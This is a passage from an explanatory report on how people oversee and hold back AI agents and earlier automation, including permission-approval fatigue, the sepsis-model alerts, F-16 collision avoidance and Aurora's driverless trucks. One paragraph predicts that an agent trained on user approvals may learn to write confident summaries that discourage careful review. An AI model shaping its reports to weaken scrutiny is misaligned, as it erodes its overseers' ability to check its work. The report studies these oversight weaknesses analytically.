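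The amount of review depended on the work. One developer read and approved every line that went into a larger shared system, while another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations. Reviewing everything took too long, so developers used shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries. Some also deferred to the agent on subjects they knew little about, so they supervised least where they were least able to spot mistakes. Light supervision can therefore mean either that a developer has good reason to trust the agent or that the developer has no way to judge it.

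A year later, in *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and the researchers suspect that the last figure is too low. The 48% is hard to reconcile with the results from Anthropic's testers, though people can read a command carefully and still not recognise that it is dangerous.

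Respondents read permission prompts more selectively than an overall approval rate would suggest. More than three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write files, delete them or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so for unexpected requests. While an agent was working, 69% would interrupt, redirect or stop it if necessary. This is consistent with the finding that developers seldom monitor agents continuously, because someone can notice that a run has gone wrong without watching all of it.

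Deadlines mattered too. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said they read none of the code. A tool that learned from this person's approvals would relax its checks because of a deadline. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and that permission systems shouldn't treat them as stable preferences.

### Does supervising wear down the supervisor?

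In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves people with the rare and difficult interventions while taking away the routine practice that prepared them. A developer who no longer writes code gradually gets worse at judging it, while the agent produces more code to review.

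They also describe a feedback loop. If a developer trains its agent on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage careful reading. Users would then approve more actions while reviewing them less carefully. This is a prediction, and they don't show that it has happened to any agent.

The evidence for the main argument is uneven. Anthropic's testers became less alert within a session, but sleep might have restored their alertness. Lasting loss of skill is a separate claim, and much of the evidence for it comes from older forms of automation or other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise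 actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how quickly a programmer's judgement declines and whether regular practice would be enough to preserve it.

One proposed remedy is for the agent to finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, instead of asking about each one. Another is to require explicit confirmation only before consequential steps. A third is for reviewers to record their own opinion before seeing the agent's. This would make them less likely to follow a bad suggestion, but it could also increase disuse. In the Army experiments, most students who answered first went on to reject a much better detector.

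Other remedies change the job itself, such as requiring breaks, rotating reviewers, having staff regularly do the task without AI, and no longer rewarding people for how much output they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, which is essentially what Anthropic did with its testers. If reviewers caught seven of 50 planted errors, their employer would know that their catch rate was about 14%, far below the 80% assumed in the earlier calculations of when a check is worthwhile. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better.

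### What a click reveals

A user's approval is very weak evidence that a command is safe. As a rough illustration, suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that users block 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and 3% of safe ones, which is the overall refusal rate among real users. The corresponding rates for auto mode are 89% and 0.4%.

| Reviewer | Chance that an approved command is dangerous | Chance that a refused command is dangerous |
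| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Typical user | 0.9 in 1,000 | 4.5 in 1,000 |
| Auto mode | 0.1 in 1,000 | 182 in 1,000 |

These rates come from different people and different versions of the software, so only the broad pattern is reliable. A typical user's approval barely changes the odds that a command is dangerous. A refused command is several times more likely to be dangerous, but more than 99% of refused commands are still harmless, because people mostly refuse for other reasons. A user's agreement with an agent's advice may be no more informative than their approval of its commands. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports an experiment in which 50 analysts went along with an AI agent's preference on 86% of analytical decisions, although a coin flip had determined which option it favoured.

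A rejected plan is probably more informative, because the user makes one decision about something readable before the work begins. The 39% rejection rate shows that many users evaluate the plans they see. But they may reject a plan because Claude has misunderstood the request or chosen a design they dislike. Unless the user gives a reason, a rejection is therefore better evidence about whether the agent understood the job than about whether it is dangerous.

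An interruption is informative because the user noticed something and stepped in without being asked. In Anthropic's earlier usage data, users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction. The absence of an interruption is much less informative, because the user may not have been watching.

The default also affects how much we can learn from a session's mode. In July 2026, a session in Manual mode might only have meant that the programmer had never opened the settings. Now that new sessions start in auto mode, somebody has usually chosen Manual, and the reason matters. Kunsman's reason is that mistakes on production infrastructure could be catastrophic, and he would need very strong evidence of reliability before that stopped mattering. Another programmer may have gone back to Manual after auto mode let through a command that deleted a week's work, which would be much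 better evidence of how safe the agent and its classifier are.

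## How workplaces change what a technology can do

A programmer working alone can change an agent's permissions in seconds. In an organisation, what the agent is allowed to do also depends on how staff earn promotion, who keeps the records, and which other jobs depend on the one it would take over. Historians and sociologists studied these influences long before AI agents existed, mostly by looking at far less capable machines.

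### Invention and use

Edgerton's *From innovation to use* (1999) argued that historians had confused the history of technology with the history of innovation. Most histories of technology record who built something first, but pay much less attention to how many people went on to use it and for what. Edgerton's later book *The Shock of the Old* gives the example of the German army, which is remembered for its tanks but took more than 600,000 horses into the Soviet Union in 1941. Shapin's review of the book, *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, adds that the technologies we notice most are often not the ones that matter most.

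Edgerton also wants historians to compare a technology with whatever people would have used instead. If an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 invoices and the company's old software makes 25, the agent prevents five errors, however impressive it is in a demonstration. A company that leaves the agent idle loses little, even though it has a capability it isn't using.

Counting use has its own bias, though. It works well for finding out what a technology is doing now, but it is a poor guide to what the technology could do in ten years. In 1900, for example, it would have made the car look trivial beside the horse.

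### One program, two workplaces

In the late 1980s, a large consulting firm bought thousands of copies of Lotus Notes, a program for sending email and sharing documents and discussions. Its chief information officer hoped that consultants in different offices would stop solving the same problems from scratch. Orlikowski (1992), in *Learning from Notes*, reports on 91 interviews from the months before and after Notes reached one office in 1991.

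The consultants used Notes for email and a few other personal tasks but shared little expertise through it. The firm expected them to charge nearly all their hours to clients, and they couldn't charge for learning Notes. It also promoted only a few of them and pushed the others out, so they had reason to keep to themselves any knowledge that set them apart. One consultant said that if he shared his expertise, "you'd get the credit not me". Others worried that they would be blamed if a stranger in another city relied on something they had written and it was wrong.

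The firm's technical staff used the same software much as the chief information officer had hoped. They discussed technical problems in shared databases and built their own. They didn't have to bill their hours or compete for promotion in the same way.

Orlikowski (2000), in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*, concludes that the program a firm buys is only part of the technology it ends up with. The rest comes from what people repeatedly do with it, which she calls a technology-in-practice. Habits reinforce themselves, as when consultants who opened Lotus Notes for two minutes a day got little out of it, which confirmed their belief that it wasn't worth more time. But Orlikowski sees limits to what people can make of a technology, and notes that an air traffic controller's workstation allows much less improvisation than a home computer.

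Incentives may not explain the whole difference between the two groups. The technical staff understood computers better, and the firm had told the consultants very little about Notes. A few weeks before it was installed, one of them asked whether it was a new version of a spreadsheet program. The firm's principals are a better comparison, because they were consultants too but had already reached the top, and they were less worried about sharing what they knew. The interviews cover only the first few months, and Orlikowski warns that habits could have changed later.

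*Managing Use not Technology* (Orlikowski, 1999) reports that the managers responsible for Notes judged it a success by counting user accounts, servers and databases. A company that counts AI licences or tokens could make the same mistake.

A law firm that bills by the hour has a similar problem with agents. If an agent cuts a ten-hour job to one hour, and the firm charges $300 an hour, the firm loses $2,700 in fees unless it changes its prices or fills the time with other billable work. Reluctance to use the agent for this reason would be friction, because making the agent safer would not reduce the loss.

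### When a test resembles the job

In 1993 the sociologist Trevor Pinch argued that we can draw conclusions about later use from a test only if we judge the two to be similar. No test is identical to actual use, so somebody has to decide which differences matter, and other people can dispute that decision.

Nuclear missiles are an extreme case, because nobody could try them under the conditions they were built for. MacKenzie (1990) interviewed 140 engineers, officers and officials for *Inventing Accuracy*, his history of missile guidance. The United States fired its test missiles from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, but in a war its missiles would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics argued that variations in gravity along the untested route could push the warheads off target, and defenders replied that they had measured gravity well enough to correct for it. In *Reading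 Response*, a commentary on MacKenzie's book, Loukissas (2006) notes that people used doubts about accuracy to argue both for a more dovish defence policy and for larger warheads.

Even when a prediction comes true, people can dispute whether it supports the model. During Britain's 2001 epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease, modellers predicted that cases would fall if vets quickly slaughtered livestock on farms next to infected ones. The government adopted the policy and cases fell much as predicted. The chief scientific adviser told Parliament that this was good evidence for the models. But *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) cites a later review which found that new infections had peaked between 19 and 21 March, before the policy took effect, so the policy couldn't have caused the first part of the fall.

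Christley and colleagues also noticed that when a model disagreed with the data, modellers blamed local circumstances, such as over-reported cases or farmers moving cattle out to pasture, but when it agreed, they credited the model. AI developers can do the same by checking for broken tests only in the tasks a model failed. Some tasks really are broken, so the remedy is to check the passed tasks just as closely.

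Suppose a company is considering an agent that scored well on a benchmark of software bugs. The score is a limited measure of reliability, and the benchmark also leaves out much of the job.

| In the benchmark | In the company | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A written problem with a known solution | A customer's vague complaint | The agent fixes something that wasn't broken |
| All the necessary files | Reasons for the code that only colleagues remember | It removes an odd-looking line that another team needs |
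| A project nobody else is changing | Several people and agents working at once | Two correct changes conflict |
| A copy to throw away afterwards | A system that customers are using | A mistake does damage before anyone notices |
| An automatic score at the end | Perhaps no feedback for weeks | The agent repeats the mistake elsewhere |
| Nobody to answer for the result | A manager who has to approve it | The work waits for someone who understands it |

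In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble professional work. Their example is GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam rewards remembering the law, which language models do well, more than the judgement needed for a legal filing. The rule works well for law but less well for programming, where running tests is both an easy way to score an agent and an ordinary part of the job.

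An operator who doesn't want an agent can always find another difference between the benchmark and the office, and a developer can always dismiss it as unimportant. They would get further by agreeing in advance which differences matter and then running a trial that removes them. For example, the company could give the agent last month's bug reports exactly as customers wrote them and have the engineers who fixed those bugs judge the results. That would address the first row of the table and part of the second, but it wouldn't show what the agent does to a live system.

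### The certainty trough

Missile engineers knew a great deal about what could go wrong with their guidance systems, and were often less confident in them than people who relied on the missiles without having built them. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) generalises this pattern by plotting people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from the making of knowledge about it. Uncertainty is high among those who produce the knowledge and among outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology. It is low in between, in the "certainty trough", among people who are committed to the technology but rely on what the producers tell them.

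The VIPER microchip shows how this can happen. Researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed it in the 1980s for jobs where a hidden fault could be dangerous, and set out to prove mathematically that the design matched its specification. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, recounts that *New Scientist* called it "the mathematically perfect chip" and that a businessman put much of his small firm's capital into the technology. Computer scientists in Cambridge and Texas, including Avra Cohn, who had carried out part of the proof, sharply criticised the claim of proof. The businessman sued the ministry, but his firm ran out of money before the case came to court.

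Christley and colleagues found a similar division over disease models. One modeller described how hard it was to persuade policymakers to use a model while also explaining that it was wrong. A user of such models spent little time on their uncertainties and assumed that scientists had checked them.

But people who build a technology don't always see its weaknesses, because being close to it gives them more reason to overlook its faults as well as more opportunity to notice them. Christley and colleagues cite Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers and found that they were "certainly not critics" of their own models. They had spent years on this work, and Lahsen thought that scientists in neighbouring fields could sometimes judge the models better.

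Applied to AI, the trough predicts that engineers who train and test a model will be less sure of it than the executives who announce it. Some evidence from 2026 fits this. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence about AI's effect on Anthropic's research, while OpenAI's head of products wrote confidently that models could do far more than most people experience. But they were addressing different questions, and executives also have a financial incentive to promote their products. A fair test would be to ask both groups how likely an agent is to finish the same job without a serious mistake, and then have the agent do the job.

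Customers could fall almost anywhere on the curve. A manager who chose the agent and promised savings to the board is probably in the trough. A company that has built its business around a competitor's product is on the far side. An accounts clerk who corrects the agent's mistakes every day is harder to place, because MacKenzie measures distance from the making of knowledge. The clerk knows nothing about how the developer trained the model but may know more than the developer about how the agent handles Belgian invoices.

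The lag between what developers believe and what operators allow therefore depends on whom at the developer we ask. If an executive thinks an agent could do 90% of a job alone, its engineers think 70%, and customers let it do 50%, the lag is 40 points by the executive's estimate and 20 by the engineers'. The engineers' estimate isn't necessarily right, because the trough describes how confident people are, and confident people can be correct. But if an engineer has seen the agent fail and can describe how, operators can check that description.

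### People who don't use it

Around 2000, the sociologist Sally Wyatt and her colleagues studied people who weren't using the internet and found that some had gone online and then given it up. Policymakers tended to assume that non-users lacked access and would go online once they had it. Wyatt divided non-users by whether they had ever used the internet and whether they had chosen not to use it.

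| Type of non-user | Used it before? | Own choice? | An example with AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resister | No | Yes | An editor who wants to do the editing herself |
| Rejector | Yes | Yes | A shop that tried an agent for customer emails and went back to staff |
| Excluded | No | No | A clinic whose insurer won't cover AI |
| Expelled | Yes | No | A team that lost access when head office cut the budget |

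A survey that asks only whether firms use agents will mix together firms that don't use them for different reasons. Suppose 40 of 100 firms say no. Of these, 15 never had access (the excluded), 10 lost access (the expelled), 10 chose never to try an agent (the resisters), and only 5 tried one and then decided against it (the rejectors). Some of those 5 may have stopped because of the price. Counting all 40 as evidence that agents are dangerous would be a large overestimate.

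The other groups can still provide evidence about safety. A resister may have heard about a competitor's accident. A team may have lost its agent because the security department caught the agent copying customer data. The department's decision is then evidence about safety, even though the team had no say in it. So it helps to know who made the decision as well as why.

Orlikowski's consultants used Notes, but not for the purpose the firm had bought it for, so they wouldn't appear in Wyatt's table of non-users. A lawyer who uses an agent only to fix grammar would also count as a user in most surveys. MacKenzie warns against dismissing resistance to a technology as irrational before asking whom the technology is best for. The consultants were right that sharing their expertise would have helped the firm more than it helped them.

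### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists at a large American hospital where three departments had AI tools. One tool was for detecting breast cancer, one for detecting lung cancer, and one for estimating a child's age from a hand X-ray, which helps doctors diagnose growth disorders.

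In all three departments, the tools often made radiologists less certain. A tool's result would differ from a radiologist's first opinion with no explanation, and the radiologist had to decide what the difference meant. Only the lung specialists consistently used the results in their final decisions. When a result differed from their opinion, they re-examined the scan to try to work out what the tool might have detected, and sometimes changed their minds. Radiologists in the other two departments had no such routine, and they looked at the results but generally didn't use them in their diagnoses.

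A hospital's records would have missed this difference, because all three departments would have been listed as using AI with a doctor in charge. In one department, doctors combined the tool's results with their own knowledge, while in the other two the hospital was paying for a second opinion that had little effect.

The study doesn't show that the lung department's patients did better, and it can't fully separate the effect of the workplace from that of the tool, because each department used a different tool. A tool that flags many harmless spots gives radiologists less reason to investigate the next flag. But investigating takes time, and a radiologist with a long queue of scans may ignore an accurate tool as readily as a poor one, in which case the non-use is friction. The lung specialists' rejections were more informative because the specialists had first looked for a reason to agree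 with the tool.

Lebovitz and colleagues' findings also suggest that a human reviewer makes an AI system safer only if the job includes the time and the means to investigate disagreements with it. A developer can help by showing which part of the scan led to the result, but it can't reduce the number of scans waiting for review.

### AT&T and the telephone operators

By the early 1890s, inventors had built machines that could connect telephone calls automatically. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, didn't begin replacing its operators with these machines until the late 1910s, and it converted its last manual exchange in 1978. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross have studied why one company took so long to automate what looks like one simple task.

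A telephone operator asked callers whom they wanted and plugged a cable into the right socket. She also noted what to charge for the call, dealt with wrong or missing numbers, and arranged connections with operators at other exchanges. AT&T had built much of its business around this work. To replace her, it had to give customers telephones with dials and teach them to dial. It also had to assign numbers that machines could handle, print new directories and find another way to record charges. Because it couldn't convert every exchange at once, the new machines had to work with exchanges that still relied on operators.

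Automation had the most to offer in the largest cities, where operators found it increasingly hard to manage connections. A city with 10 exchanges has 45 pairs to connect, and a city with 100 has 4,950. In a small town, a few operators could remain cheaper than automatic equipment for decades. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automatic switching spread as the equipment became cheaper and local markets grew.

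Very little of this delay had to do with danger. Smaller telephone companies were using automatic exchanges well before AT&T, so outsiders could see that the machines worked. But early switches couldn't run a big-city network, and engineers had to develop the machines while managers reorganized the company to use them. An estimate of the automation overhang in 1920 that counted every remaining operator would have included towns where the machine cost more than it saved and cities where it wasn't ready.

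A company that wants an agent to pay its suppliers may find that the clerk who does this now also remembers which supplier sends duplicate invoices and which one will wait a week for payment. The company has to reassign those duties before the agent can take over. It has an advantage over AT&T, because an agent can often use the company's existing software, whereas AT&T's switches couldn't use the old cables and sockets as an operator had. So although AT&T's sixty-year conversion is a good guide to what causes delay, it is a poor basis for estimating how long a company's delay will last.

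### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the path of electricity, with large economic effects arriving over decades. They separate inventing a method, building products with it, individual decisions to adopt those products, and the spread of adoption through society. A better model speeds up only some of these steps. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity didn't show up clearly in productivity figures until about 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work.

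Narayanan and Kapoor think safety slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Developers can't anticipate every condition in which people will use a complex model, so testing misses problems, as happened with a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis. Learning from experience is also slow in such work. A program can teach itself chess in hours by playing millions of games, because losing does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because each round required more driving on real roads, and companies could expand that driving only as far as safety allowed. Regulators set further limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to remain normal in high-stakes work.

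They cite as evidence a list of about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about people, such as judging criminal risk or the risk of child abuse. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Safety may be one reason, but probably not the only one. Simple models are cheap, an official can explain them in court, and a complicated model may predict hardly any better when it has only a few facts about each person. If an agency keeps its old formula because a new one isn't worth the trouble, that isn't evidence that the new one is dangerous.

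They also argue that adoption figures exaggerate how much people use AI. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If 40% of workers were also using it, the average user used it for between 1% and 9% of their working hours.

The speed of AI adoption in 2026 is the best evidence against this argument. The share of legal professionals using generative AI more than doubled in a year, and Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in about 15 months. Electricity spread far more slowly, plausibly because a factory owner had to put up a new building to benefit from it. An agent works on the computers a company already owns and can do some of the reorganising itself, for instance by writing the program that links two old databases.

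A forecast of decades therefore already looks wrong for programming, but much less clearly wrong for consequential work. Anthropic develops the model it is adopting, and most of its work is software, which is easy to test and usually easy to undo. Lawyers have adopted AI very quickly but given it little autonomy. The figure for lawyers counts anyone who uses AI for work at all, and courts still hold lawyers responsible for checking every citation. It would be much stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor if, within the next few years, hospitals let AI agents prescribe without review or banks let them refuse loans on their own.

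Fast adoption also changes the technology. MacKenzie points out that the more people use a technology, the more experience and investment go into improving it, so a product may become the best because it was popular first. Coding agents have had this advantage since their early versions, with programmers finding their mistakes every day. If a hospital allows an agent only to advise doctors, it gets a record of good and bad advice, but no record of what happens when the agent acts. The restriction may be right, but under it the hospital will learn little about whether the agent could safely act on its own.

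## Cases where caution can be compared with outcomes

Later evidence sometimes helps show whether an operator was right to hold a system back. An American hospital switched off a sepsis warning system, F-16 pilots worried about software that could take the controls from them, and a truck manufacturer asked for a person in the driver's seat of a self-driving truck. None of these systems is a language-model agent, but in each case someone who knew a different part of the work did not share the developer's confidence.

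### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, built a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from a patient's record. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. More than half of American hospitals use the tool, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

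Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, while perfect predictions would give 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The AUC was 0.63, which means that if one stay with sepsis and one without were picked at random, the model would score the stay with sepsis higher only about 63% of the time.

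The AUC doesn't show what happens on a ward, because staff see alerts instead of rankings. Wong and colleagues therefore also counted alerts at a score of 6 or higher. That threshold was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
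| Without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model raised alerts for 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and about 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Some of the correct alerts were of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 alerts, about one in 38, were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

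Epic replied that the threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to assess many patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but caught less than a third of the sepsis cases. Tuning the threshold also can't improve the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A billing code shows that a hospital charged for treating sepsis but is a poor guide to when the sepsis began. An evaluation based on such codes can count an alert as a success even if it arrives after the doctor has made the diagnosis.

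Michigan Medicine, unlike most hospitals that bought the model, can be said to have held back. In April 2020, it paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. The pandemic had made the problem worse. In a study of 24 hospitals, daily alerts rose by 43% in the weeks around their first COVID-19 cases, although the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since COVID-19 patients were often very ill, but nurses still had to respond to them.

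The nurses' complaint was a safety signal, although it concerned false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed cases. They could see that most alerts led to nothing, but only a study of the records could reveal the 1,709 stays in which the model had missed sepsis. The complaint was also partly friction, because sepsis is uncommon enough that even a good model produces many false alarms.

Epic's revision helps separate the two. Version 2, released in November 2022, is a different kind of model that Epic trains on each hospital's own data. It also uses a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But the study also found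 that performance varied a good deal between institutions, most alerts were still false, and there were still too many of them.

Epic had therefore largely answered the researchers' objection but not the nurses'. A hospital that switched off version 2 because of the number of alerts would be giving up a model that ranks patients much better than version 1. The improvement is hard to measure exactly because the hospitals and the definition of sepsis both changed between evaluations. Version 2 also uses data on the drugs and procedures a patient has received, so some of its accuracy may come from detecting what doctors already suspect.

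Michigan's result didn't apply everywhere, either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The highest result matched Epic's own figure. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A cautious hospital could have learned more from testing the model on its own patients than from Epic's or Michigan's figures.

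### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Three-quarters of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The pilot may be disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up without needing permission or any other input from the pilot, who may be unable to respond. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

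Its developers had good reason to trust it. By autumn 2010 they had completed 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes of this kind.

Pilots worried about a different failure, in which the system took over when nothing was wrong. F-16 pilots dive steeply and fly close to the ground on purpose, which a system could mistake for an error. A needless fly-up could spoil an attack, or cause a collision if another aircraft was flying just above.

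The engineers who designed Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last even though it was the reason for building the system. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment, when a pilot in control would normally have pulled up already. Acting earlier would leave a larger margin for error but would more often interrupt pilots who were flying safely.

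The tests gave stronger evidence that the fly-ups worked than that needless ones were rare. By the rule of three, 1,670 fly-ups without a failure imply a failure rate of at most about 1 in 560 under test conditions. But needless takeovers have to be counted per flight, and there were only 103 test flights. Even if none had occurred, by the same rule the rate could still be as high as one in every 34 flights, which pilots would hardly have tolerated. Only ordinary flying could provide much more evidence about that rate.

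The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2013 and 2014. Nhut Ho, Joseph Lyons and colleagues then interviewed F-16 pilots for a field study and published the first year's results in 2017. Pilots generally trusted the system and had received it well, though many kept what the researchers called a healthy scepticism. Reports of lives saved increased their trust. When something went wrong, they tended to blame faulty hardware instead of the system's design, so a fault did not necessarily make them reject the idea.

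The interviews also revealed an unexpected problem with the cockpit display, which shows when a fly-up is getting close. Pilots might begin to use it to judge how low they could safely fly, although it was meant only as a warning.

A journalist for Fighter Sweep who interviewed current and former F-16 pilots had not yet met one who disliked the system. The site describes a case in which a student pilot's aircraft was diving at 652 knots, seconds from hitting the ground, when the system began its recovery at 8,760 feet.

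The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Counting a pilot as saved means judging that the pilot would otherwise have died, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious. The count doesn't measure how often the system interfered needlessly, and the interviews are better evidence of that. The system was unfinished when it entered service. In 2016, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the squadron that had tested it was still testing fixes for problems found in the field.

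The pilots' objection was a safety signal because it identified a way the system could cause harm, and they accepted the system after its design dealt with that problem. Refusing the finished system for the same reason would have been closer to disuse.

Waiting also had a downside. An F-16 crash in 2001 killed a test pilot, Major Aaron George, and the photographer Judson Brohmer. An officer from George's old squadron said Auto GCAS could have saved them, according to Edwards AFB, where the squadron is stationed. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* dates the research back nearly three decades, so parts of the technology already existed when the crash happened.

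The system saved four pilots in its first 20 months of service. At that rate, it would have saved nine or ten in the four years between the end of the main tests and September 2014. This estimate is rough because four is a small number to extrapolate from. The Air Force also needed some of those years to prepare and install the software, so the estimate is an upper limit, and probably a generous one, on how many pilots died because of caution in that period.

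### Aurora's truck observer

Aurora developed the Aurora Driver, a system that drives heavy trucks, and also operated the freight service that used it. Aurora (2025) announced on 1 May that it had completed its safety case and begun regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston without a human driver. Less than three weeks later, it put a person back in the driver's seat.

Paccar, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put an observer in the front. An observer had already been riding in the back on some trips. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson (2025), wrote that Paccar made the request because of "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". He was confident that safety didn't require the change, and cited the nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind the safety case. Aurora agreed to the request out of respect for a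 long-standing partner.

Neither company explained which parts were prototypes or what might go wrong with them. Axios's *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) reported that Urmson had not elaborated and that Paccar declined to comment. The observer's job was also unclear. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck and that the Aurora Driver would handle everything, including pulling over. But Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the observer could intervene if needed. If a part of the truck failed, the observer might prevent a crash by braking, but would add very little if unable to brake.

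Paccar designed the trucks, so it may well have known something that Aurora's tests had missed. But its explanation changed. In July 2025 its chief executive, Preston Feight, said that having a driver in the truck "seems like the smartest idea", according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Earns First Revenue in a Quarter of Milestones* (2025). He didn't mention a faulty or untested part, and wouldn't say when Paccar might reconsider.

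Paccar had to consider its reputation as well as possible liability. FreightWaves' *Aurora keeps person in the driver's seat for driverless hauls* pointed out that Aurora had masked the logos on the Peterbilt truck it showed at the launch. That may be routine for a prototype, but it would also have kept Paccar's brand out of the photographs if something went wrong.

Aurora changed trucks so that it could run without what it called a "partner-requested observer". In October 2025 it announced plans for another fleet, for which it bought International tractors, hired the engineering company Roush to fit them with its equipment, and completed a new safety case. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the trucks began work on the Dallas–Houston route in July 2026 with no one behind the wheel. A roadside assistance worker sometimes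 rides in the back on longer routes, but Aurora says this person has no part in the driving.

On 28 July 2026, Feight said that Paccar still had no plans to remove drivers from its trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). The exception is Peterbilt trucks that use technology from another developer, Kodiak, and run with nobody in the cab on private roads in the oilfields of Texas and New Mexico. Paccar's caution therefore depends on where the truck is going. This could reflect a concern about safety, because private roads have less traffic, but it could equally reflect a concern about lawsuits.

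The day after Feight spoke, Urmson said Aurora had 25 trucks in operation, only a handful of them the new Internationals, and expected to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year. In October, *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) reported that some self-driving trucks in Texas had no backup driver.

None of this shows whether the Peterbilt trucks needed an observer. Aurora reported in July 2025 that its system had needed no interventions, but it was running only three trucks at the time. Aurora (2026) reports nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, including those with an observer in the front seat. Kalra and Paddock's calculation for cars required 275 million miles without a death, more than 600 times as far. The International trucks can't show whether the Peterbilts needed an observer either, because they don't have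 Paccar's prototype parts.

The observer seems to reflect both signal and friction, in proportions an outsider can't determine. A better test may come when Paccar finishes its own production platform for self-driving trucks, which is meant to use Aurora's third-generation equipment. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that production of that equipment should start in the second half of 2027. If Paccar still wants a driver once the prototype parts are gone, those parts were not its only reason for wanting one.

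### What made an objection useful

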